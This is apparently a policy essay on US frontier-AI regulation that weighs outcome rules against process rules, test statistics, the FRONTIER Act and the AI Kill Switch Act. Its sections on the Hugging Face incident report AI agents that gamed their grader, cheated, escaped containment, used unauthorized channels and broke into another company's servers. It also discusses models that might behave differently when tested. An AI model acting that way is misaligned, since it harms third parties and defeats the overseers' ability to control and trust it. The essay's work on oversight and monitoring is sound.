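Even so, Volkswagen got around its limit for years. Software in its diesel cars apparently detected the laboratory's equipment, and on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times as much pollution as the legal limits implied. Regulators found out only after a small non-profit group paid a university researcher to test two cars on the road. A company can also pass a test honestly and still cause harm. Early air bags met a standard that used crash-test dummies the size of an average man, and they killed children and small adults in minor crashes. Regulators later added dummies of other sizes. Coglianese (2017), in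 *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, warns against treating outcome rules as a panacea, though he does not reject them over such failures.

Coglianese is more doubtful about outcome rules for AI. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue that general-purpose models have too many uses, and change too quickly, for one fixed test to make them safe. They would still expect an AI braking system to pass the same test as any other brakes. For general-purpose models they prefer management-based rules, with specific requirements for well-understood problems, such as requiring a chatbot to give a crisis hotline number to someone who asks about self-harm.

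The variety of AI uses is a weaker objection to an outcome rule for frontier models, because such a rule would cover a few severe harms and ignore the thousands of ordinary uses. The other objection, that the outputs that matter may be hard to define or practically impossible for an outsider to monitor, applies fully to severe harms. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar problem in the EU's AI Act, which relies on accuracy, robustness and consistency as stand-ins for good performance. These suit a system that labels pictures, since a tester can compare its answers with the right ones, but the paper finds them hard to apply to an agent that chooses its own steps.

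*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that under an outcome rule, a judge asks only whether the company achieved the result, and can use the same test for a machine as for a person. A duty of reasonable care is harder to apply to a machine, because judges compare a person's conduct with what other people would have done. The article suggests requiring an AI system to do at least as well as a human in the same situation, but says that most activities have no agreed measure of performance. The comparison is also a poor guide to catastrophic risk, since no person answers questions from millions of strangers at once.

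### Four outcomes a rule could fix

Congress could make developers liable for the harm their models cause. The great advantage of liability is that nobody has to predict how the harm will happen. Its main weakness for catastrophes is that no company could pay for one, as the debate over an FDA for AI brought out. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, thinks that insurers could make frontier developers more careful, especially about catastrophic accidents that don't involve a product, because market pressure does little to prevent those. But he concludes that this would require government intervention. Harm is also difficult to trace to a developer. A person who builds a weapon may have consulted several models, and the developer of a model running on that person's own computer would have no record of its use.

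A capability limit would apply before any harm occurred. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans in September for an extreme version, a permanent ban on "superintelligence". WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that their definition covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance, or that could dominate humans. A regulator would need a test for that, and some current models already beat people at many tasks. A narrower limit, such as one on finding software flaws, would also take a tool away from the people who repair them. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) describes the tradeoff in setting any threshold, which disrupts safe work if it is low and lets danger through if it is high.

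A limit on the tested failure rate would apply to the model together with its safeguards. Testers would ask for forbidden help many times and count how often they got it. Such a limit would track the harm more closely than a capability limit, and it would let a developer release a powerful model that reliably refuses dangerous requests.

Finally, Congress could require companies to have a specific ability, such as being able to shut a model down. This is easier to check than the absence of a danger, because the company can demonstrate it.

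| Outcome fixed | Can officials measure it? | Is the result available in time? | Can they trace it to a company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realized harm | Usually, after the event | No | Often not, if a stranger misused the model |
| Capability limit | Roughly, and the answer depends on the test | Yes, if testing comes before release | Yes |
| Tested failure rate | Only with many runs, and only for the requests tried | Yes, if testing comes before release | Yes |
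| Ability to shut down | Yes, with a drill | Yes, but it helps only if someone notices the danger | Yes, unless others hold the weights |

### What a test can prove

The AI Security Institute, the UK counterpart of CAISI, found that a model completed a simulated attack on a computer network in 3 of 10 runs. The estimated success rate is 30 percent, but the exact 95 percent interval is about 7 to 65 percent. This interval is the range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well.

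Suppose a law banned any model that completed this attack more than 20 percent of the time. After these ten runs, the true rate could be anywhere from 7 to 65 percent, so whoever had the burden of proof would lose, whether the developer had to prove that its model was below the limit or the agency had to prove that it was above. A hundred runs with 30 successes would narrow the range to between 21 and 40 percent, which would be enough to show that the model was over the limit.

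Showing that something almost never happens takes more work. If a model fails 1 percent of the time, the chance that it gets through *n* independent runs without a failure is 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5 percent at 299 runs. A developer that wants to show a failure rate under 1 percent with 95 percent confidence therefore needs 299 runs with no failures, or 473 runs if one fails.

This test would also reject many models that meet the limit. A model that fails half a percent of the time would complete 299 runs without a failure only about 22 percent of the time. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring thousands of runs, which is feasible for short questions but expensive for simulated attacks that take hours. Testers would need about 3 million runs without a failure to rule out a failure rate above one in a million.

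A 1 percent limit may also be too loose for the harms at issue. Someone who makes 100 independent attempts against a model with that failure rate has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Attackers also deliberately look for requests that the testers missed, much as Amazon found a way around the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable. The calculation measures only how the model responds to requests like the ones in the test.

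Tests of general ability have problems too. METR, a research group that tests frontier models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR got three incompatible time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If a law had set a limit on time horizons, OpenAI could have cited the lowest figure and its critics the highest.

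Regulators of drugs and cars also have to work with uncertain tests. An agency's rule can specify the number of runs, the requests used and the burden of proof, so everyone knows in advance what counts as passing. But a developer could challenge each of these choices in court, as carmakers did with the crash-test dummy.

### Models that reason about the test

Volkswagen's cars could recognize a test only because someone had programmed them to. An AI model may change its behavior during a test without its developer intending it. OpenAI described such a case after its agents broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

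The agents were taking a test of their ability to attack software. Some found the test's published description and scoring code and tried to work out what the grader would accept. Most already had the right answers by cheating, but believed the grader would also check how they got them. Many continued their attack on Hugging Face for that reason, although OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this "metagaming", which means reasoning about how a test or training process works in order to score well.

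In this case, thinking about the test made the agents behave worse, so their behavior is not evidence that they pretended to be safe. But a model that can work out what a grader wants might also work out that a safety test rewards refusals, and refuse only during such tests. The scores were also a misleading measure of the agents' skill, since many had solved the assigned problems by cheating. Nor did the scores measure the agents' readiness to attack a company unrelated to the test.

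Federal emissions law expressly banned "defeat devices", which Volkswagen seems to have installed. A similar ban would cover an AI developer that trained its model to spot regulators' tests, but it would be hard to apply to a model that learned to do so without anyone's instruction. Road tests exposed Volkswagen, so a better remedy may be to check how models behave in ordinary use as well as in the laboratory.

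### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share models and datasets. An OpenAI research model that was never meant for release was mainly responsible for the July attack. OpenAI had reduced the model's safeguards for the test but tried to keep it off the internet. The agents got out through flaws in OpenAI's own systems, exchanged messages through unauthorized channels, and searched other companies' computers for answers. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took full control of one, and obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious.

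The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft both define a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports the same figures in a June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who introduced the FRONTIER Act a month later. OpenAI's account of the break-in mentions no injuries, and cleaning up dozens of servers should cost far less than $1 billion. A court might not count copied data as property damage. A rule that applied only after harm on that scale would therefore not have covered the break-in.

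The bills avoid this gap by regulating the risk of such harm. An official could have argued that agents able to do this to Hugging Face might do $1 billion of damage to a bank or a power company. That argument is reasonable, but it is a prediction that the developer could dispute. An outcome rule was attractive because nobody would need to argue about predictions.

A rule with a much lower threshold would have worked better. Congress could forbid a developer's models from entering anyone else's computers without permission, regardless of the damage. The companies that signed the White House accord in September have already promised something similar. Officials could check compliance with a yes-or-no question, and the July attack would plainly have broken the rule.

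Even then, tracing the attack would have required OpenAI's help. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on July 19, and the next day the company linked its agents to the intrusion and then told Hugging Face. An outcome rule would therefore need support from a management-based rule requiring companies to keep records of what their agents do.

The more important question is which rule could have prevented the attack. OpenAI's own timeline suggests several:

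- **May 12:** an agent leaves the first message for other agents in a shared software service.
- **May 26:** an agent reaches the internet without permission.
- **Late May:** an internal team notices messages between agents and forbidden internet access.
- **July 5:** after an outage, the security team opens an incident and begins repairs.
- **July 8:** agents regain access to the internet.
- **July 11:** agents break into Hugging Face.

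A design rule requiring developers to turn off internet access during dangerous tests might have changed little. OpenAI had already turned it off for many tasks, and the agents got out through an internal service that needed limited internet access to download software. Only a rule requiring complete physical separation would have closed that route, and it would also have made ordinary testing harder.

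A management-based rule would have addressed the clearest mistake, which was that the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know what the other team had seen in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or did not act on. If OpenAI had been required to report every escape to one responsible person, who had to approve further tests, it might have stopped in time. The rule might also have failed, since the security team responded in July and the agents were still back on the internet within days.

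An outcome rule for containment looks at least as good. If the law had required that no model under test reach the internet without permission, OpenAI would have broken it on May 26, more than six weeks before the attack, and the breach would have been a simple matter of fact. Small escapes are a far better basis for an outcome rule than catastrophes, because they happen often enough to be counted and usually do little damage.

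But penalizing a company for every escape gives it a reason not to look for them. Congress could lower the penalty for developers that report their own failures promptly. Outsiders would also need enough access to check developers' reports. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to analyze the incident, but only the events of July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes May and June, when the warnings appeared.

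### The AI Kill Switch Act

Two days after OpenAI admitted its role, U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). It would require large developers to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down completely. The bill sets an outcome because it lets companies choose how to build the switch. It covers models whose training would cost more than $100 million at cloud-computing prices, and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them.

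Developers would have 15 days to report a "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security. If the secretary decided that such an incident had occurred, he could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. The company would have 48 hours to ask him to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. He would have five days to answer, and silence would count as refusal. The company could then go to the federal appeals court in Washington. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the bill would let a company go to court without waiting for a second order. Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million for disobeying an emergency order.

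The bill's triggers are much lower than $1 billion. An incident counts if a model's unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in economic damage. It also counts if the model interferes with a shutdown, hides what it is doing from a monitor, or pursues a goal that its developer did not intend, all of which can happen before anyone is hurt.

Yet the bill would probably not have covered the event that made it famous. Its definition of an incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents were taking a test. OpenAI could also have pointed out that the bill applies to models a company offers to others, while the main model was for internal use. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and that the test stopped being controlled when the agents got out.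 But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so a court would have to decide.

The clause about unintended goals has a similar problem. OpenAI had told the agents to solve the test, and they attacked Hugging Face to do so. This could mean that they pursued the intended goal by forbidden means, or that the goal changed along the way, because some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials for the group. Congress could fix both problems by covering any model that leaves its test environment, whatever its goal and whether or not the company sells it.

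Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) describes worries that the bill is a "knee-jerk reaction to a single incident". The text on Lieu's website is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, so at least the drafting was not a reaction to it. The timing may also explain why the bill fits the incident so badly.

Reason's other criticism comes from Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who fears that companies will meet the government's standard and stop there, creating "a sort of false baseline of safety". This is a serious objection to a rule based on a tested failure rate, because a developer that reaches 0.9 percent would have no legal reason to go lower. The objection is weaker against a shutdown requirement, because a working switch gives a company little reason to neglect its other precautions. Thierer also doubts that the government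 could use the power quickly enough to stop an intrusion.

The July incident supports that doubt. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it was unable to stop its agents. It began stopping the test runs on July 19, after its alarm went off, but the agents had broken into Hugging Face eight days earlier. As *Who Can Say No?* puts it, a person "cannot stop what they cannot see". By July 19 the agents had also gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. A switch that works in a drill with a cooperative model might not work against agents that control the computers it depends on, so a useful drill would have to include an attempt to resist the switch.

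The bill does not require shutdown drills. The department could investigate a company, but the bill requires a check on a shutdown only after the company has carried out an emergency order. Officials might therefore not discover that a switch was broken until the day they needed it. A yearly test would be easy to add.

The bill also shows how an outcome rule can conflict with agency procedure. The department would have 90 days to write its first rule on the switch and would have to issue another every year. A 60-day comment period and two White House reviews of typical length would take about seven months, so the department would have to miss the deadline or persuade a court that it had good cause to skip the comments. Congress could avoid most of this by writing the requirement for a working switch into the statute and leaving the department to inspect the switch.

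### Process rules and stand-ins for harm

The strongest argument for process rules is that a bad outcome may come too late for regulators to correct. A regulator can fine a carmaker and order a recall, but it cannot undo an epidemic. *Who Can Say No?* argues that older ways of checking dangerous industries assumed officials could describe the risks in advance and mostly undo the harm, and that neither assumption holds for frontier AI. On this view, officials should judge how carefully a developer worked, because waiting to see whether it was careful enough is too dangerous. The chemical safety rule adopted after Bhopal follows the same logic, since a record without disasters cannot show whether a plant is safe or merely lucky.

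Defenders of outcome rules can accept this and answer that regulators can use tests as a proxy for the harm. Officials enforce a tailpipe limit without waiting for pollution to make people ill. In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, the regulator needs a measurement closely tied to the harm, and the harm itself can remain rare. The objection about timing then fails, and the rule's effectiveness depends on how well the test predicts the harm.

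For AI, some stand-ins for the outcome are better than others. A score on a biology test is a weak one, because it is several uncertain steps away from an actual weapon. Escapes from a test environment are stronger evidence about loss of control, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face had to escape first. OpenAI found a possible earlier signal when it looked back at a training run that had contributed to the model. As the run went on, agents more often probed the limits of their environment and passed messages they were not supposed to send.

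However, OpenAI found those trends after improving its monitoring with the benefit of hindsight. It would be harder to choose the right signal before an accident. The monitoring also relies partly on reading the reasoning that models write as they work. If the law capped the rate of suspicious reasoning, a developer could comply by training its models not to write such thoughts down, and the signal would be lost. A regulator may learn more from this measurement if it does not punish companies for the result.

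Outcome rules suit events that are common enough to count and small enough to survive, such as escapes, unauthorized access to other companies' computers and failed shutdown drills. Engineered pathogens have no such record of small failures, and the available tests can more easily show that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. For such dangers, the law has to rely more on process, including a duty to run the tests and let outsiders repeat them, even though the evidence for planning rules is mixed.

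Congress could also write a ban on unauthorized access directly into a statute. Unlike a passing score on a biology test, the ban would not need an agency to keep revising it.

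## Agencies that can act quickly

Rules about frontier models will need frequent revision, and even a ban that never changes needs officials to enforce it. Bagley wants agencies to do such work without years of paperwork, but his article is about which procedures to distrust and does not explain how to design an agency that can act quickly. Congress has already let some agencies act first and justify their actions later, and the results in other fields suggest what would work for AI.

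### Legal tools for speed

Congress can exempt an agency from the APA in the same statute that gives it a task. The pandemic relief law of March 27, 2020, gave the Small Business Administration 15 days to write rules for emergency loans and exempted it from the APA's notice requirement. Lenders began taking applications on April 3. In 2023 the agency's inspector general estimated that $64 billion of the loans were potentially fraudulent. A comment period would probably have prevented little of this, because a major weakness was that lenders could rely on borrowers' own statements. An AI office in a similar hurry would take less risk by skipping advance comments on its first reporting rule than by failing to check the reports.

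A deadline makes an agency faster only if missing it has a consequence. A company that wants to test a new drug on people sends its plan to the FDA and may begin after 30 days unless the agency orders a hold, although it needs the agency's approval to sell the drug. The 30-day system lets officials allow acceptable plans to go ahead without formal approval and spend their time on the doubtful ones. Congress could treat frontier models the same way, letting a developer file its test results and release the model after 30 days unless the agency objected in writing. An understaffed agency might miss the date and let a dangerous model through. It might also object automatically to gain time, so the statute would have to require it to give a reason that a judge could review.

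A statute can also treat an agency's silence as a refusal, which gives the company a decision to challenge. The AI Kill Switch Act does this. The FRONTIER Act goes further for emergency orders. A provisional order lapses after 45 days if the secretary has not ruled on the developer's objection, and he cannot then make it final.

Congress can let a rule take effect at once and require the full procedure afterwards. Since 1970 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration has been able to issue an emergency standard when workers face "grave danger" from a new hazard. The standard binds employers on publication and also serves as the proposal for a permanent standard, which is due within six months. The agency issued nine emergency standards before the pandemic, and courts blocked all or part of five. In November 2021 it required large employers to have their workers vaccinated or regularly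 tested. An appeals court suspended the standard a day after publication, and in January 2022 the Supreme Court blocked it because Congress had not clearly authorized such a broad health measure. A statute for AI emergencies should therefore name the dangers it covers, because judges are likely to be suspicious of emergency powers with vague limits.

Expiry dates make such powers easier to accept, but agencies and legislators find ways around them. Federal law lets the Securities and Exchange Commission halt trading in a stock for ten days without a hearing. In the 1970s the commission halted trading in one company's shares for about a year by issuing one ten-day order after another. The Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that it could not keep renewing the orders on the same facts.

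Drug law is a closer parallel to AI, since chemists used to alter the fentanyl molecule slightly to stay ahead of the list of banned drugs. In February 2018 the Drug Enforcement Administration used a temporary power to ban the whole family of related drugs for two years. Congress extended the ban repeatedly and made it permanent in July 2025. The temporary order let the agency respond to a fast-changing danger long before Congress passed a permanent law. But the temporary ban lasted more than seven years, and a renewable order on an AI developer could also last far longer than first planned.

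An agency also needs people who understand the models, and federal hiring takes about 100 days on average. Congress can let an agency skip the usual competition for jobs and pay above the general scale, but the agency still has to use those powers. In December 2014 Congress let the Department of Homeland Security create its own hiring and pay system for cybersecurity experts, but the department didn't launch it until November 2021.

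### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Another way to get expertise quickly is to license private organizations to inspect the developers. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan proposed this in the Great American AI Act, the draft they released in June 2026. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, CAISI would have licensed the private verifiers, received incident reports and written voluntary standards. The bill would have established CAISI in statute and authorized $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, about ten times the allocation that AP reported. CAISI could also have charged fees and paid technical experts more than the federal pay scale allows.

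The draft barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, and Roll Call reported that CAISI's authorities would also end after three years. These expiry dates would force Congress to revisit a law written for an early stage of the technology, but they would also raise the problem Nielson describes with rules that companies do not expect to last.

The sponsors split the draft into separate bills and put its safety provisions in the FRONTIER Act, introduced on July 23. In a press release reproduced by Capitol Releases, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though he also saw flaws. The bill as introduced in the U.S. House gives CAISI no role. An under secretary of commerce for AI security would write the rules and license the verifiers. The secretary of commerce would fill this post without Senate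 confirmation, which avoids a delay that can leave senior posts empty for months but also removes a public hearing on the appointee.

#### What the under secretary would have to do

The bill requires the new office to put all its regulations through notice and comment, and three sets are due within 180 days. These three sets cover the minimum contents of developers' safety frameworks, the licensing of verifiers, and which changes to a model or framework are large enough to need a new disclosure. Two White House reviews of typical length and a 30-day comment period would take up all 180 days, leaving no time for drafting. Congress could let the office issue these first rules as interim rules. The president could also waive the White House reviews, since they are required by executive order.

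The under secretary must then reconsider the framework rules every year, review the coverage thresholds every two years and publish the reasons, read every incident report developers submit, and send Congress an annual summary. Bagley's complaint about accumulated requirements applies to this list.

Two clauses are especially relevant to his concerns. The first allows the under secretary to raise the threshold of 10^26 computing operations, which would cover fewer models, but only Congress could lower it. The second governs the secretary's emergency power. Before making the finding that a final order needs, the secretary must prepare a technical assessment using his published methods for judging catastrophic risk, but he can skip it if he has published none. A secretary who wanted to preserve his discretion would therefore have a reason not to publish any.

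#### How the verifiers would work

Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years would have to hire a licensed verifier, which the bill calls an independent verification organization. The verifier would have access to the developer's records, staff and systems, and would report at least every six months on whether the developer's safeguards were adequate. The under secretary and the developer would receive each report at the same time, so the developer could not get it softened before the under secretary saw it.

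The bill treats safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A private company would therefore weigh lives against economic gains, which is as much a judgment about values as about engineering. But the work would be quick by government standards, because a verifier's report is not an agency rule and needs no comment period or White House review. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill partly because industry specialists have more capacity than the Commerce Department, which would set the licensing criteria and intervene only in emergencies.

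The bill is less clear about what happens after a bad report. The developer has 14 days to tell the verifier what it will do about the recommendations, and the verifier has seven days to judge whether that is enough. A developer can be fined up to $1 million a day for denying access or failing to file its response, but the bill lists no fine for filing on time and changing nothing. The under secretary's rules must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", but the text does not make clear whether developers or verifiers must take that action. Unless Congress clarifies this, a verifier could find serious faults for years, and nobody could order the company to fix them until the risk became imminent.

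Verification could also be slow to start. Developers would have to hire a verifier one year after the under secretary licenses the first one with room for a client, and the bill sets no date for that license. If the licensing rules arrived on time and the first license followed three months later, the duty would begin about 21 months after Congress passed the law. At the recent pace, the top model would change about 13 times in that period. If the office never issued a license, the duty would never begin. Congress could prevent this by setting a date after which developers would have to hire a verifier that met criteria written into the statute.

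#### State laws and the next Congress

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. This ban is narrower than the one in the June draft, but the July text sets no end date, so the ban would last until Congress repealed it. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected at a December panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI", referring to the three-year limit in the June draft.

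The bill could also leave the public without state or federal safety frameworks for a time, even if the under secretary met every deadline. The ban on state rules would take effect as soon as the bill became law, while developers would have a year to publish a federal framework.

The industry's case for a single standard has some merit, since California and New York already set different deadlines for incident reports and other states could each add their own form. But opposition to the ban comes from both parties. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year version, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Representative Chip Roy, a Texas conservative, called preemption a "non-starter" in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

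The November elections changed the bill's prospects. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the next House and 56 in the Senate. Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not endorsed her changes by the start of December. Her summary of November 19 replaces the ban with "floor preemption", so state laws more protective than the federal one would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That would close most of the gap in timing, but someone would have to decide which laws are more protective. For example, a state might allow more days than Congress for an incident report but require a stricter audit.

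Neither version has become law. The Science Committee approved its share of the June package over the summer, but Saxena found that none of those bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Bills not passed before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to start again. In the next Congress, the Democrats will need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and Trump can still veto the bill. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain for this reason.

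### Europe and Britain

The European Union has already given the European Commission many of the powers that Congress is debating. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. Developers have had duties under the Act since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through outside experts, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

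A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold, but it can sell the model without permission. Developers of models above 10^25 operations have the heaviest duties. A panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office to a danger, which gives officials a reason to act before anyone has been hurt.

The Commission also has to follow procedures. It must consult a board of national governments before it tests a model. Before it imposes a fine, it must show the developer its preliminary findings and hear the reply. The EU's courts can then cancel, lower or raise the fine. Unlike an American comment period, these procedures give a hearing to the company under investigation rather than to anyone who wants to comment.

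Europe was still slow to reach this point. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, without specific rules for general-purpose models, and its power to enforce the rules for those models began more than five years later. Most of that time went to passing the law and phasing it in. Models already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. An American reformer who wants speed should therefore worry about how long Congress takes to pass a law and the dates the law sets, as well as what the agency does afterwards.

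Britain's AI Security Institute opened in November 2023, within months of the government's decision to build a team of AI specialists. It has no statutory power over developers and tests their models by agreement. Because it does not issue rules, it could start work without legislation or a comment period, and companies have little to challenge in court. By December 2025 it had tested more than 30 models.

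The institute also shows the limits of testing without enforcement power. In December 2025 it reported that its staff had found general ways around the safeguards of every system they had tested. Developers have good reason to use such findings to repair a model before release, but the institute cannot stop them from releasing it unrepaired or ending their cooperation. Its staff are well placed to inform a regulator, but they cannot do a regulator's job.

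| Decision | Who makes it | How fast | If the agency does nothing | When a court can look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum contents of safety frameworks (FRONTIER Act) | The under secretary | 180 days after enactment | Developers must still publish a framework after a year | After the final rule |
| First verifier license (FRONTIER Act) | The under secretary | No deadline | No developer has to hire a verifier | After a refusal, or in a suit over delay |
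| Restricting a model (EU) | The European Commission | No deadline | The model stays on sale | After the decision |
| Testing a model (UK) | The developer and the institute, by agreement | As fast as they agree | The developer releases the model when it likes | Rarely, since nothing binds the developer |

### Inspectors from the industry

Most people who understand frontier models work for the developers or used to. Any office or verifier will have to hire from that group, and some of its staff will hope to return to the developers. Bagley's account of capture suggests that an agency can listen to an industry without serving it, but the risk of capture is greater when private inspectors do the work.

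American aviation shows the risk of delegating oversight to the company being overseen. The Federal Aviation Administration lets some Boeing employees carry out parts of its certification of the company's planes. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. A House committee reported in 2020 that employees who were supposed to represent the agency had sometimes failed to tell it about problems they knew of.

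Verifiers under the FRONTIER Act would be further from the developers, because they would be separate organizations and would lose their licenses if they lost their independence. But each developer would choose and pay its verifier, as the factories in Gujarat did with their auditors. Only a handful of companies would meet the $5 billion and $10 billion thresholds, so a verifier that lost one client might lose much of its income. The under secretary could order another assessment to check a finding, like the repeat measurements that improved the Gujarat audits. Assigning verifiers to developers and paying them from a common fund would help more, but the bill requires each developer to hire its own.

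Employees are another check on a friendly inspector. The June draft would have given reinstatement and double back pay to workers whose companies punished them for reporting violations of federal AI law. The July bill dropped this protection. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the bill, points out that an employee could still use the bill's confidential reporting channel but could then be fired. Restoring the protection would put a duty on companies and take up almost none of the agency's time.

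### Speed in the wrong hands

An agency that can write a rule in a week may also be able to repeal one in a week. In April 2025 Trump told agencies to repeal regulations they judged unlawful, and to use the good cause exception to skip public comment where the law allowed it. He also ordered the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when federal law overrides state AI laws. On July 1, 2026, the commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a policy statement under which some state AI laws, such as Colorado's, would be "impliedly preempted", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no such authority. If EPIC is right, a court can ignore the statement, but it might still discourage a state legislature from passing a new bill.

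Congress can respond by making safety requirements quicker to impose than to repeal. For example, it could let an agency impose a temporary safety requirement at once but require notice and comment before the agency withdrew a permanent one. A legislator who feared overregulation would want the reverse, and as Bagley says, no level of procedure is neutral. Bagley favors less procedure in general, so his conclusion gives no reason to keep the steps that protect safety rules from repeal, but a defender of AI oversight can find one in Nielson's argument about costly investments.

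Officials can also use quick powers to act on a grudge, as Anthropic argued the Pentagon did when it called the company a supply-chain risk. General rules are harder to aim at one company than orders are, so Congress should put as much as possible into rules. Where orders are still needed, publicity helps. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary must publish final emergency orders, but provisional ones go only to congressional committees, within three days. A short public notice of each provisional order would let outsiders ask why one developer had been singled out.

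### Presidential control after *Trump v. Slaughter*

For most of the last century, Congress could protect a regulator from political pressure by making it a commission whose members the president could not dismiss over policy. The Supreme Court approved this arrangement for the FTC in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). In 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic FTC commissioner. She was told only that her service was "inconsistent with" his administration's priorities, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

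On June 29, 2026, the Court ruled 6–3 for the president and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Congress may no longer protect members of commissions that exercise executive power from at-will dismissal, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*. In a separate case the same day, the Court preserved the Federal Reserve's independence, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026).

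These rulings weaken one of Bagley's main examples as a model for AI. He pointed to the Federal Reserve as an agency with light procedure and broad public respect, but much of that respect may depend on its independence from the president. Courts would probably treat a new AI commission that wrote binding rules and punished companies more like the FTC than the Federal Reserve. Congress could still require a bipartisan commission with fixed terms, but a president could dismiss any member who resisted him.

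The under secretary in the FRONTIER Act would have no protection either, and would serve under a president whose staff have opposed similar duties. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's bill, which would have required large developers to write safety plans and report incidents. The bill died in the state senate. An under secretary who shared that view could write weak framework rules and license no verifiers without breaking the law much beyond missing a deadline.

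Other safeguards do not depend on who runs the agency. Congress can write the most important duties into the statute, as the FRONTIER Act does with safety frameworks, so that they apply even if the agency writes no rules. The bill also lets state attorneys general who sign up to receive the reports sue developers for penalties, and the president cannot fire these officials. But a federal lawsuit over the same violation would pause the state's case. A president who wanted to protect a company could have the Justice Department sue first and settle for a small penalty, and the settlement might end the state's case permanently. Congress could let the state's case continue unless the federal penalty reached some minimum.

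EU law addresses the same problem by forbidding members of the European Commission to take instructions from any government, though national leaders nominate them. No American institution outside the Federal Reserve now has both comparable protection and the power to punish companies.

### Staff and pay

None of these designs will work without people to run them. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill creates the under secretary in a single line of its definitions. The bill authorizes no money and gives the office no special power to hire or pay experts, although the June draft did both for CAISI. Its only fees cover the cost of running a register of large developers. The office would still have 180 days to write its main rules. At the average federal hiring pace, someone who applied on the first day would start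 work with about 80 days left.

The essay also expresses doubt that a new office would do better than CAISI, which has lost its director and Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher. Representative Scott Franklin said in June that he had worked to secure more money for CAISI in the 2027 budget (Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The July bill would not automatically transfer that money to the new office along with the work. The June draft authorized $100 million a year, but Congress would still have had to vote for the spending separately.

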